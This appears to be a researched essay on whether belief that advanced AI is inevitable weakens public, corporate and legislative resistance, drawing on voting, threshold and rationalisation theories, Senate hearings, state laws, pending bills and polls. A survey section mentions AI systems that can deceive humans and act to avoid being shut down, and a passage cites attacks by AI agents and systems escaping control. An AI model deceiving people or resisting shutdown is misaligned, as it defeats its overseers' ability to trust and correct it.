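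She decides not to campaign if the chance drops below 0.005. A neighbor who only has to sign a petition, at a cost of 1, will still do so at 0.004. Someone who put the chance at 0.001 all along would never have campaigned. On this account, inevitability claims mostly affect people who were already close to their threshold, and discourage strikes before petitions. The chance also depends on what people count as success. Someone who would be satisfied with a five-year delay can reasonably see a better chance than someone who wants to stop AI forever, and a person who gives up on stopping AI may put the same effort into regulating it.

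People also act out of duty, or because they enjoy it. If marching with her friends is worth 2 to the campaigner, the total comes to 6 even at the lower chance, and she goes. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a duty term to the theory of voting in 1968, and critics asked whether it made the theory true by definition, since anyone who votes must have felt enough duty. Ordeshook (2006), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, replied that nobody makes this complaint when we explain that people enter restaurants because they are hungry. The comparison seems fair, except that we can find out whether someone is hungry without watching them enter a restaurant. So a researcher who explains activism by duty has to measure duty separately from the activism, ideally before people hear that AI is inevitable.

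Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007) argue in *Voting as a Rational Choice* that the small chance of making the difference in a large country makes political action futile only for selfish people. In an election with a million voters, where each side expects between 47 and 53 percent, the chance that one vote decides the result is about 1 in 120,000. If the right result is worth $10,000 to the voter personally, her vote is worth about 8 cents. If she thinks the better candidate would bring a benefit of $10 to each of the country's three million people, her vote produces an average benefit of $250. That is worth $25 to her if she cares about strangers a tenth as much as about herself. A larger population makes her vote less likely to decide the election but increases the number of people who benefit, and these effects roughly cancel out.

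Few voters calculate anything like this, but many seem to think of politics as a contribution to the general good. If so, an inevitability claim could seriously weaken resistance by leading people to dismiss a chance of making a difference that they had some reason to take seriously. The result also depends on the race being close. Someone who is sure to win has as little reason to take part as someone who is sure to lose, so confident predictions that the public will defeat AI could also discourage people from acting.

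Edlin and colleagues also describe a feedback that limits how far discouragement lowers turnout in elections. When people stay home, each remaining vote is more likely to be decisive, which draws some of them back. A strike works the other way, because each worker who drops out makes success less likely and striking more dangerous for those who remain.

### Waiting for others

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled cases where how much a person could lose by acting depends on how many others act. Each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. A teacher without tenure, for example, probably has a higher threshold for striking than one with tenure.

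Ten employees could each decide whether to sign an open letter against their company's use of AI based on how many colleagues have already signed. Say the number they need, their threshold, is 0 for the first person, 1 for the second, and so on up to 9. The first person signs alone, which is enough for the second, and their two signatures bring in the third. Eventually all ten sign. But if the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1 and the other nine people's stayed the same, only the first person would sign.

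Other groups are much sturdier:

| Thresholds of the ten employees | How many sign |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| 0, **2**, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 10 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, **2**, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 10 |
| 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 10 |
| 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3 |

In the third group, three people will sign even if no one else does, so the same change from 1 to 2 has no effect. Even adding 2 to everyone else's threshold doesn't stop the letter (fifth row). Adding 3 does, and only those first three people sign.

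An inevitability claim could raise thresholds, because people may want more company before they join a fight that looks hard to win. If it does, the size of the effect on each person would be a poor guide to the effect on a protest. Granovetter modelled a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the spread of the thresholds increases, the number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. So if an experiment found that a message about inevitability makes the average person slightly less willing to protest, turnout might not change at all, or it might fall from nearly 100 people to about six.

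For the same reason, the absence of a protest is weak evidence that people are content. Two towns with the same opinions about a data center could respond quite differently because only one has somebody willing to be the second person to protest. Friendships also affect who joins. Granovetter describes a man who will join a crowd of 100 once half of it has joined. If he counts everyone equally, he holds back when 48 people have joined. But suppose he knows 20 people in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and counts each friend twice. He then sees 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins. Someone who hears on the news that everyone has accepted AI may therefore give more weight to what her colleagues are doing.

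People also have thresholds for adopting a technology. A student who would rather not use a chatbot may start once enough of her classmates do, so a forecast that everyone will soon use AI could speed up adoption and slow protest.

The threshold model is better at explaining why protests are hard to predict than at predicting them. It is also hard to test, because nobody can observe a person's threshold until that person acts. David Dozier tried to test it with records of when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. He estimated thresholds from 18 villages and used them to predict the outcome in the other five. His predictions were far better than those from standard methods when women's characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but worse when they explained less. Granovetter cautions that some of those characteristics could not have been measured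 in advance.

### Opposition that stays hidden

In the threshold model, people can see how many others have acted, but they often can't see how many would like to. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, distinguishes between a person's private preference, which they would reveal in a secret ballot, and the preference they express in public. Preference falsification means misstating one's private preference in public because of what others are expected to think or do.

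In his model, a person who publicly takes a side gains rewards such as friendship and safety, which increase with the number of people on that side. But if she picks the side she privately dislikes, she feels more discomfort the further her public position is from her real view. When the opposition looks small, most people who dislike the government therefore support it publicly, which keeps the opposition looking small.

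One of Kuran's illustrations has a tipping point at 20 percent. If people expect less than 20 percent of the public (weighted by influence) to oppose the government openly, even those few give up and open opposition shrinks to nothing. If they expect more, the most discontented openly oppose it first, others follow, and eventually everyone joins. In another illustration, too few people privately want a revolution for any change in expectations to start one.

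His main historical case is Iran. In September 1977, the CIA judged the country an island of stability, and the shah fell 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. Afterward, historians found so many causes that the revolution seemed bound to happen. Predictions that AI's opponents will lose could be wrong in the same way, although a lack of visible opposition doesn't show that most people secretly oppose AI.

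The comparison with Iran is limited because people in a democracy can usually criticize AI without fearing the secret police, and pollsters can ask them what they think. Preference falsification seems more likely in a workplace whose managers have staked their reputations on AI, or at a laboratory where doubters might lose friends as well as jobs. If residents are hiding their opposition to a data center, more of them should vote against it in a secret ballot than speak against it at a public meeting.

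Kuran also assumes that a person's influence on the outcome is so small that she ignores it, whereas Edlin and colleagues think that people who care about others have good reason to consider theirs. If Kuran is right, persuading people that AI is unstoppable discourages them by making them expect to be on the unpopular side. It doesn't discourage them by making their efforts seem pointless, because they never expected to change the outcome.

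### Rationalization and reactance

In the mechanisms described so far, people still dislike AI and change only what they do or say. Expecting AI to win might also change how they feel about it. Rationalization means coming to like an outcome, or to mind it less, because it seems certain. Reactance is the opposite response, in which people want a freedom more, and push back, because something threatens it.

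Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) propose in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* that people rationalize a restriction if it is absolute, meaning complete, certain and permanent, and resist it otherwise. The researchers found this pattern in two experiments on driving rules, where people resisted even a restriction that was very likely but not certain. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They’re Stuck With*, Kristin Laurin explained that if nothing can be done, "I'm better off if I just give up," but if there is a chance of winning, it helps to want the restricted thing more.

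This suggests that the wording of claims about AI matters a great deal. A teacher who learns that software will definitely grade her students' essays next year may start to see its advantages. If she learns that the school board will probably approve the software, she may value grading essays herself more than before. Someone who says that AI is almost certain to take over could therefore provoke more opposition than someone who says nothing. If futility explained the teacher's response, we would instead expect her willingness to act to decline gradually as her chance of success declined.

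An earlier theory makes a different prediction for the "almost certain" case. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, argue that people begin to rationalize before an outcome is certain. As an unwelcome outcome becomes likelier, people find good things about it (the sweet lemon), and as a welcome one becomes less likely, they find fault with it (the sour grapes). They applied the idea to the 2000 US presidential election, which few people thought was settled in advance. The two theories may be compatible because an election result doesn't restrict anyone's freedom. A new AI model might seem like an election result to someone who reads about it in the news, but like a restriction to someone whose employer requires her to use it.

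According to Kay and colleagues, only people who care about an outcome rationalize it, because the others have nothing to come to terms with. In a bandwagon effect, by contrast, people support whoever seems popular, and undecided people change their views most. Inevitability claims would be producing a bandwagon effect if they made AI more attractive mainly to people who had no opinion about it.

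*Inaugurating Rationalization* reports that people rationalize an expected change more once it takes effect, so people may become more accepting of AI when it arrives in their own workplaces than when they hear forecasts of AGI.

### Builders who expect rivals to build

Technology leaders, like ordinary citizens, could be discouraged from resisting AI. In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not." If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He added in the email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from court records, that the project would obviously support all regulation. Altman was worried about who would win the race, and he responded by adding a competitor when he, Musk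 and several others announced OpenAI that December.

On this reasoning, a replaceable developer does no harm by building AI. In *Stop calling it inevitable*, the entrepreneur and author Faisal Hoque grants that Amodei's version of the argument is "not a trivial point," but objects that Amodei and other executives are themselves driving the development they call unstoppable. But every company can justify building this way by pointing to the others.

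Suppose five companies could build a dangerous AI system. If one quits, the system arrives a month later, and if all five quit, it arrives five years later. Each company values each month of delay at 2 and would lose 50 by quitting. A company that quits alone loses 50 to gain 2, so each one carries on and correctly says that its own departure would have changed little. But if all five quit, each loses 50 and gains 120, the value of 60 months of delay.

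In this example, the belief that others will build AI is self-fulfilling. The companies all continue if each expects the rest to continue. But if each expects the rest to quit, its own choice decides whether the five-year delay happens, so it quits too. The numbers are invented, and the outcome in which they all quit is fragile, because the last company left could have the whole market to itself and would build if that earned it more than 120. If even one company is determined to build whatever the others do, the claim that AI will be built is true regardless of what the companies expect of each other.

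Governments too may race only because they expect a rival to, as in Grace's game. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the United States has no urgent need to build AGI quickly if China has no plans to. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the race between the two countries began as a fiction and to a significant extent still is. According to this argument, the fiction is promoted mostly in the West by people who benefit from it, and the real race is among American companies. The paper also quotes Axios journalists who recalled that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials came back to China.

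A false claim that China is racing to build advanced AI can become true if China's leaders see the United States racing and decide they must race too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) urges the United States to avoid "provoking a race that all humanity could lose." That advice makes sense only if China's plans depend partly on American behavior. This is plausible, but showing it would require evidence of how Chinese leaders made their decisions, because they might have pushed for advanced AI anyway for economic reasons.

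Expectations also attract investment, whether or not the public shares them. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes how forecasts of AGI and fear of losing the race help justify projects such as Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. Once a company has paid for a data center, it has a strong reason to use it, even if the forecast that persuaded investors was too optimistic.

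### Forecasts of doom

The futility calculation helps to explain why warnings that AI could kill everyone might either mobilize people or paralyze them. Such a warning greatly increases the benefit of success. The campaigner from the earlier example might decide that a law limiting AI is worth 100,000 because it might prevent human extinction. Even a chance of 0.0001 would then make her effort worth 10, and she would campaign. But if she thinks AI will kill everyone whatever anyone does, her chance is zero, and her effort is worth nothing however large the benefit.

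The probability of doom is therefore a poor guide to whether a forecast will discourage people. Someone who puts the risk at 90 percent, but thinks a treaty would cut it to 20 percent, has more reason to act than someone who puts it at 10 percent and thinks nothing would change it. MIRI pairs its warning with a demand for a halt, which should mobilize people who accept both, but people who hear only that superhuman AI will destroy humanity may despair.

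It is also unclear whether people would rationalize their own extinction. Laurin and colleagues suspect that some restrictions are too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalize, even when the restrictions are certain to happen, such as a government announcing that it will arrange all marriages. Kay and colleagues also discuss a rival theory, from Jon Elster and George Loewenstein, that people dread a bad event more as it becomes more likely. People seem more likely to rationalize AI in the office than AI that kills everyone. Dread would keep them opposed to AI that kills everyone, but it might lead them to avoid the subject instead of campaigning.

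Developers who expect advanced AI to be disastrous, but think somebody will build it anyway, can decide to build it first and try to do so more carefully. Most citizens don't have that option. A frightening forecast could therefore lead some people to campaign against AI and others to compete to build it.

### Telling the explanations apart

A survey could easily find that people who think AI is inevitable oppose it less. That result would fit several of these explanations, but it would also fit wishful thinking, in which people expect AI to succeed because they like it. Research cited by Kay and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 between expecting a candidate to win the 1980 US presidential election and preferring that candidate, which doesn't show whether expectations changed preferences or the reverse. People who never intended to do anything about AI may also call it inevitable as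 an excuse.

To separate the explanations, researchers need to change what people believe, or at least to measure private opinions, public statements and actions separately.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Futility | People who lose hope of success do less, especially when acting is costly, but dislike AI as much as before | They lose hope and still do just as much, without an unusually strong sense of duty |
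| Thresholds | People act when enough others do, so small changes can start or stop a protest | Most people act, or refuse to, regardless of what others do |
| Preference falsification | People oppose AI more in private than in public | They give the same answers openly and anonymously |
| Rationalization | People who care about AI mind it less once it seems certain | Their opinion of it stays the same or gets worse |
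| Reactance | People push back harder when AI seems likely to restrict them but they still see a way out | Opposition stays the same or falls when they learn of the threat |
| Replaceability | Developers and governments slow down if they become convinced that rivals will too | They carry on at the same speed after rivals verifiably slow down |

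## What legislators said and did

If legislators believe that nobody can stop AI, they may never write laws to slow it, whatever voters want. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for signs of this in six hearings on AI oversight held by a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023 and 2024. The hearings produced 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, including Altman, Amodei and two scientists who had called for a pause. Leach concluded that industry witnesses often treated AI as inevitable, that senators adopted the idea, and that it directly affected how they saw their role as regulators.

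### Genies and horses

Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, such as the technology industry, academia or the media. Leach then marked passages of testimony, most about three lines long, and grouped them into themes. Three themes stood out: AI could bring tremendous benefits, AI is inevitable, and American companies serve the nation's interests and values by building it.

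Leach illustrates each theme with quotations, but does not count how often people expressed it or disagreed with it. Leach also began by looking for ideas that serve the industry or rest on familiar visions of progress, which made a finding of industry influence more likely. Other statements from the hearings are evidence against that influence. At the first hearing, Senator Josh Hawley wondered whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. He said that "the answer has not yet been written" and that it was partly up to the senators to write it. Leach also counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but the paper lists 21 witnesses and labels only eight of them simply as "tech industry."

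Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle." William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, testified that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle," because anyone can read the algorithms and send the software anywhere. Booker spoke at the first hearing, on May 16, 2023 (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023), and Dally testified on September 12 (Miller, *Transcript*, 2023). Leach quotes Dally first and then writes that Booker "invokes the same metaphor," which makes it sound as if Booker took it from Dally. Booker may have heard the phrase from someone else in the industry, but it is also a cliché that people have applied to nuclear weapons for decades.

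Even if the order had been reversed, shared language would not show that a witness had changed a senator's mind. A senator who already thought AI was unstoppable might use the same image, or invite witnesses who agreed. To show influence, a researcher would need to know what senators believed before they met the witnesses, and whether they supported different laws afterward.

Leach acknowledges that Altman never told the senators outright that AI was inevitable. Altman said OpenAI could either give society time to adjust or build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once. Leach fairly objects that this leaves out the option of not building it. But at the same hearing, Altman proposed an agency that would license AI projects above a certain scale and could revoke the licenses. This suggests he thought government could restrain AI, unless he expected Congress to ignore the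 proposal.

### Blumenthal and the pause

Leach's main example of how the idea of inevitability affects policy is Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee. On July 25, 2023, Blumenthal said of the proposal to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach takes this to mean that Blumenthal also ruled out legislation that would "meaningfully shape" AI.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's official hearing record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), doesn't support that reading. Blumenthal mentioned the pause in passing. Hawley had just criticized OpenAI over contractors in Kenya who earned as little as $1.46 an hour for screening disturbing material. Blumenthal agreed that Americans should do such work and said they would need training. He then dismissed a pause because companies were in a "gold rush" with no rules and few people to enforce the law. His forecast was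 about unregulated companies, so it could equally support regulating them.

He did sound like a determinist in his opening statement, where he called AI's progress "an inexorable flow of development." In the same statement, he proposed:

- licenses for companies developing high-risk AI
- testing and audits by independent parties, or preferably by a new government body
- legal limits on some uses of AI in elections and nuclear warfare
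- public money for research on stopping AI systems that escape human control

Blumenthal thought a pause would not happen, but he supported a licensing law that might have had some of the same effect. A licensing agency can keep a dangerous system off the market, and it can slow the whole industry if its standards are hard enough to meet. He used the speed of AI development as a reason to legislate quickly.

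Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the September hearing, where Dally said the genie was out, by warning about what would happen "if we let this horse get out of the barn." According to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, he also hoped to present legislation by the end of the year. He and Hawley had just published a framework that included licensing by an independent body. At the last of the six hearings, a year later, he told two witnesses that their testimony had "assured us that the horse was not out of the barn," according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.

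In 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill under which the Energy Department would test advanced AI systems, including for the risk that people lose control of them. Developers could not release a covered system without taking part. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators were still pressing for a vote in September 2026. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote to congressional leaders. Compulsory testing is a somewhat weaker demand than licensing. But Republicans had won control of the Senate in the meantime, so Blumenthal may have asked for less because he had fewer votes rather than because he had become more fatalistic.

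Leach's argument is stronger as a point about what legislators discuss. Two of the three witnesses in July 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had signed the open letter asking for a pause. After dismissing the idea, Blumenthal asked which countries were America's closest competitors. If a subcommittee's chair regards an option as hopeless, the members may never discuss how to write it into law, even if nobody has persuaded them that it is a bad idea.

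### Whether stories move legislators

Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI governance laboratory at Purdue University, tested whether stories affect what legislators pay attention to. In late 2021, working with a nonpartisan AI think tank, they sent each of about 7,300 state legislators one of six emails, chosen at random. All the emails invited legislators to a webinar on AI. Some told a story, such as one about growing competition between the United States and China, or one about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information and fact sheets. The control email otherwise contained only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website.

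Legislators who received a story were 30 percent more likely than the control group to engage, meaning that they clicked on the material, clicked to register for the webinar or attended it. Stories did about as well as expert information. Stories and facts about social and ethical harms attracted as much interest as those about economic and geopolitical competition, among both Republicans and Democrats. Legislators were significantly more likely to respond if their states had not yet passed laws on AI.

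This is good evidence that an email can get a legislator to look at a subject, but clicking on a story is very different from voting for a bill. The control group also had less about AI to click on, so the 30 percent difference may be partly due to the topic rather than the storytelling. None of the emails told legislators that AI was unstoppable, so the experiment is little help in estimating how much such a message would discourage them, if it does at all. But the race with China, which politicians often cite as a reason not to slow down, held no special appeal.

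For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in 2022, and 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent, with the largest gain among Republicans, from 43 to 68 percent. The share who expected AI's overall long-term impact to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent.

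Hatz and colleagues found that more officials wanted to regulate AI after ChatGPT's release, even though the release might have been expected to make AI look harder to stop. They did not measure whether officials thought AI was inevitable. Only 30 percent of officials felt adequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 52 percent did not. Officials who feel uninformed may defer to the industry's experts even if those experts never claim that AI is inevitable.

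### The state laws

By the end of 2026, three large states had passed laws on the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

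Legislators in these states clearly did not think regulation was pointless. But the laws mainly make companies disclose what they are doing and, in Illinois, let outsiders check it. California's law may also miss many of the Claude models released in 2026, because it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Biden's executive order.

Two of the three states came close to passing stronger laws. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta objected. He said it singled out models for their size and cost instead of how people would use them. A year later, he signed the weaker SB 53. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version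 of the RAISE Act with a similar ban and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it down to a law much closer to SB 53.

In both states, most legislators voted to let the government keep a dangerous model off the market, and a governor weakened the law afterward. Fatalism among legislators can't explain this outcome. Industry pressure is a likelier explanation, and it continued after the RAISE Act passed. In November 2025, a political group funded by technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose Alex Bores, the act's sponsor in the State Assembly, as the first politician it would try to defeat.

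None of these bills would have halted AI development in general. A state has a reason not to try, since a developer can train its models elsewhere.

### Congress in late 2026

Senators often complain that Congress is too slow for AI. In 2023, Dick Durbin pointed out that the Senate's founders had designed it to slow things down. In November 2026, Ruben Gallego said that Congress "cannot match the speed of it," and Chris Van Hollen said that the Senate "moves like a glacier compared to the rushing stream" of risks from AI. Kendall-Taylor (2026), in *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, quotes both remarks and argues that such talk makes AI seem unstoppable and breeds "a mindset of defeat." He heads the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to talk about public issues. He says its research supports this argument, but his essay gives no figures.

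Neither senator seems to have given up on regulating AI. Blog for Arizona's *Gallego Warns AI Could Become ‘Monster on the Loose’* (2026), a partisan source sympathetic to Gallego, describes him calling for aggressive federal oversight. Van Hollen was running for Senate majority leader on a plan that would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make them liable for the risks they create. "We cannot be paralyzed by the scale of the task at hand," he wrote, as quoted in Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026). Both men were complaining about Congress, but they may think it is too slow and want to speed it up. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, were generally citing AI's rapid growth as a reason to act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026).

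Some members of Congress are now also calling for a halt. On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban "superintelligence," which they define as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it. Senator Elissa Slotkin has also called for a pause, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

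The measures before Congress range from disclosure to prohibition, but those that have become law in the states all sit near the weaker end.

| Measure | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Require published safety frameworks and incident reports; Illinois adds audits | Passed |
| Obernolte–Trahan bill | Require public safety frameworks, and override state laws on AI development for three years | Pending in Congress |
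| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Make developers submit advanced systems to federal testing | Pending in Congress |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | Pending in Congress |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development | Pending in Congress |

### Why Congress has not gone further

The most powerful opponents of a pause argue against it without claiming that it is impossible. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because the United States would lose its edge to China. But he also said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes Trump calling the danger a "hoax" and saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong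 president. Convincing them that governments can stop AI would not win their support, because Johnson thinks a compulsory pause would lose too much ground to China and Trump thinks there is nothing to fear.

Newsweek quotes Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican who is leaving Congress, as saying that technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them and fund politicians through political action committees. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote. He was fatalistic about Congress but still hoped that a future president and cabinet would act.

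Some legislators prefer narrower rules because they want what AI could provide. George Whitesides, a Democrat who is helping to start a House caucus on AI safety, rejects the choice between doing nothing and banning AI, and favors "smart, targeted solutions." Procedure also limits what Congress can pass, since most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and bills also need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged in September that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the midterms was a relatively toothless one on electricity costs.

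These politicians' statements about inevitability don't reliably show which laws they support. Blumenthal called AI's progress inexorable but still proposed licenses. Johnson thinks companies could slow down but opposes making them do so, while Sanders thinks government can stop superintelligence and wants it to. These examples don't suggest that belief in inevitability generally prevents regulation, though they cover only a few prominent people, whose public statements may not match their private beliefs.

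The belief that advanced AI is inevitable may still have kept a pause off the agenda for a time, as Blumenthal's remark suggests. Interest in a pause revived in September 2026, perhaps partly because that belief had weakened, as several laboratory leaders said that month that they should slow down. But legislators were also reacting to attacks by AI agents. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that these had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do, so fear of the technology probably accounts for at least part of the renewed interest.

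## Surveys: do people who think AI is coming regardless oppose regulating it?

Most Americans expect companies to build AGI, and most also want the government to slow AI down or regulate it tightly, so expecting AI doesn't stop people from wanting rules for it. It might still make them want rules somewhat less, or leave them unwilling to do anything to get them. Surveys offer some evidence on the first possibility but very little on the second, because telling a pollster that you support a law takes no effort.

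### Expecting AI and wanting to hold it back

The most directly relevant survey is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm questioned 2,000 US adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025. The survey's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, was behind the 2023 pause letter and wants much stricter control of advanced AI.

In the survey reported in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), respondents read descriptions of "expert-level AI," which is close to AGI, and of superhuman AI. Seventy-five percent expected companies to develop expert-level AI, while 15 percent thought something would prevent it. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67 and 23 percent. Yet 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development, and only 12 percent opposed strong regulation. Sixty-four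 percent supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe.

Since 75 percent of respondents expected expert-level AI and 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development, at least 48 percent must have held both views. By the same arithmetic, at least 39 percent expected expert-level AI and wanted an immediate pause. About half thought companies would build it with minimal safeguards, so more than a fifth of respondents must have expected this and still supported heavy regulation.

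These totals don't show whether people who expect expert-level AI support regulation more or less than everyone else. Among those who expected it, support for heavily regulated development could be anywhere from 64 percent (if everyone else supported it) to 97 percent (if nobody else did).

Bryson Gillette's comparison of people who know more about AI with those who know less is more informative. The firm asked respondents which of 16 things AI can already do and sorted them by how many they got right. The columns on holding back include people who said nobody should ever develop the technology, or that developers should wait until they can show it is safe and controllable.

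| Score on AI's abilities | Expect expert-level AI | Would hold it back | Expect superhuman AI | Would hold it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (24% of respondents) | 86% | 71% | 77% | 72% |
| Moderate (61%) | 74% | 58% | 66% | 64% |
| Low (15%) | 59% | 45% | 54% | 49% |

The people most certain that AI is coming were also the most eager to restrain it. At least 57 percent of the high scorers both expected expert-level AI and wanted to restrain it. This would be surprising if expecting AI usually led to resignation.

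However, the knowledge score also reflects whether respondents think AI is dangerous, because they got points for recognizing that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. People who believe those things have an obvious reason to want strict rules, which explains part of the link between high scores and caution. High scorers were also older and more educated than average.

People who merely described themselves as having advanced or expert knowledge answered quite differently. Of these, 46 percent supported unrestricted development, as did 39 percent of people who use AI daily and 52 percent of those who work in AI. But 39 percent of the low scorers supported it too. The self-described experts and the low scorers were both less likely than average to expect either kind of AI, so fatalism is a poor explanation for their support. Enthusiasm probably explains more of the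 support among people who use AI daily or work in it.

Some of the support for unrestricted development may also be shallow. Among AI workers, heavily regulated development was even more popular, so at least a few must have said they supported both. When respondents had to choose one position, only 5 percent wanted companies to develop advanced AI as quickly as possible.

The sponsor's views could have affected the results. Before giving their opinions, respondents read that Google, OpenAI and other companies were working on expert-level AI, which may have made its arrival seem more likely. They rated a list of harms, including human extinction, as reasons not to build superhuman AI, but they also rated benefits such as curing diseases. The firm's summary refers to "the perceived inevitability of development," although respondents had only made a forecast.

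Pollsters without the institute's agenda have found similar support for caution. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported that 8 in 10 registered voters in a Fox News poll preferred a careful approach, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China. In a September 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. That figure comes from *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a selection of polls by the campaign group Public Citizen. The argument that somebody else will build AI anyway evidently hasn't persuaded most Americans to give up on rules, at least when pollsters ask them to choose.

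### How a discouraging effect could stay hidden

Even if expecting advanced AI makes people less supportive of rules, a survey could still find more support among those who expect it. This could happen if knowing about AI makes people more likely both to expect it and to want rules.

| | Support for rules among those who expect AI | Support for rules among those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people who know little about AI | 20 of 50 (40%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
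| 100 people who know a lot about AI | 72 of 90 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| All 200 people | 92 of 140 (66%) | 34 of 60 (57%) |

At each level of knowledge, people who expect AI are ten points less supportive of regulation. But overall they are nine points more supportive, because most of them know a lot about AI. A pollster who published only the last row would make it seem that expecting AI leads people to support regulation.

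Researchers can compare people with similar knowledge, but those people may still differ in age, politics, work or how much they worry. Opinions about AI can also affect expectations. Someone who wants strict rules because she thinks AI is powerful will probably find superhuman AI easier to imagine than someone who thinks chatbots are a fad. Researchers can avoid these problems with randomized experiments that use messages about AI to try to change the belief itself.

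### Personal control and trust in government

Some polls seem to show widespread fatalism but don't measure whether people think advanced AI is inevitable. In June 2025, for example, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 US adults how much control they had over whether AI is used in their lives. 57 percent said not too much or none, and 13 percent said a great deal or quite a bit (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*).

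This question was about personal control. A job applicant can't decide whether an employer uses AI to screen her résumé, but she may still think a legislature could forbid it. The people who feel powerless also don't seem content to be so, since 61 percent of all respondents wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, up from 55 percent in 2024.

Polls about the government are more relevant to this question. A January 2026 poll of 1,005 registered voters found that 63 percent lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly (Fox News, 2026). Draeger wrote that Americans were increasingly losing faith in federal regulation, citing a fall in the share with confidence from 39 percent in 2023 to 36 percent (*Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A three-point drop between two polls of this size could easily be chance,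 and Fox News described opinion as largely unchanged.

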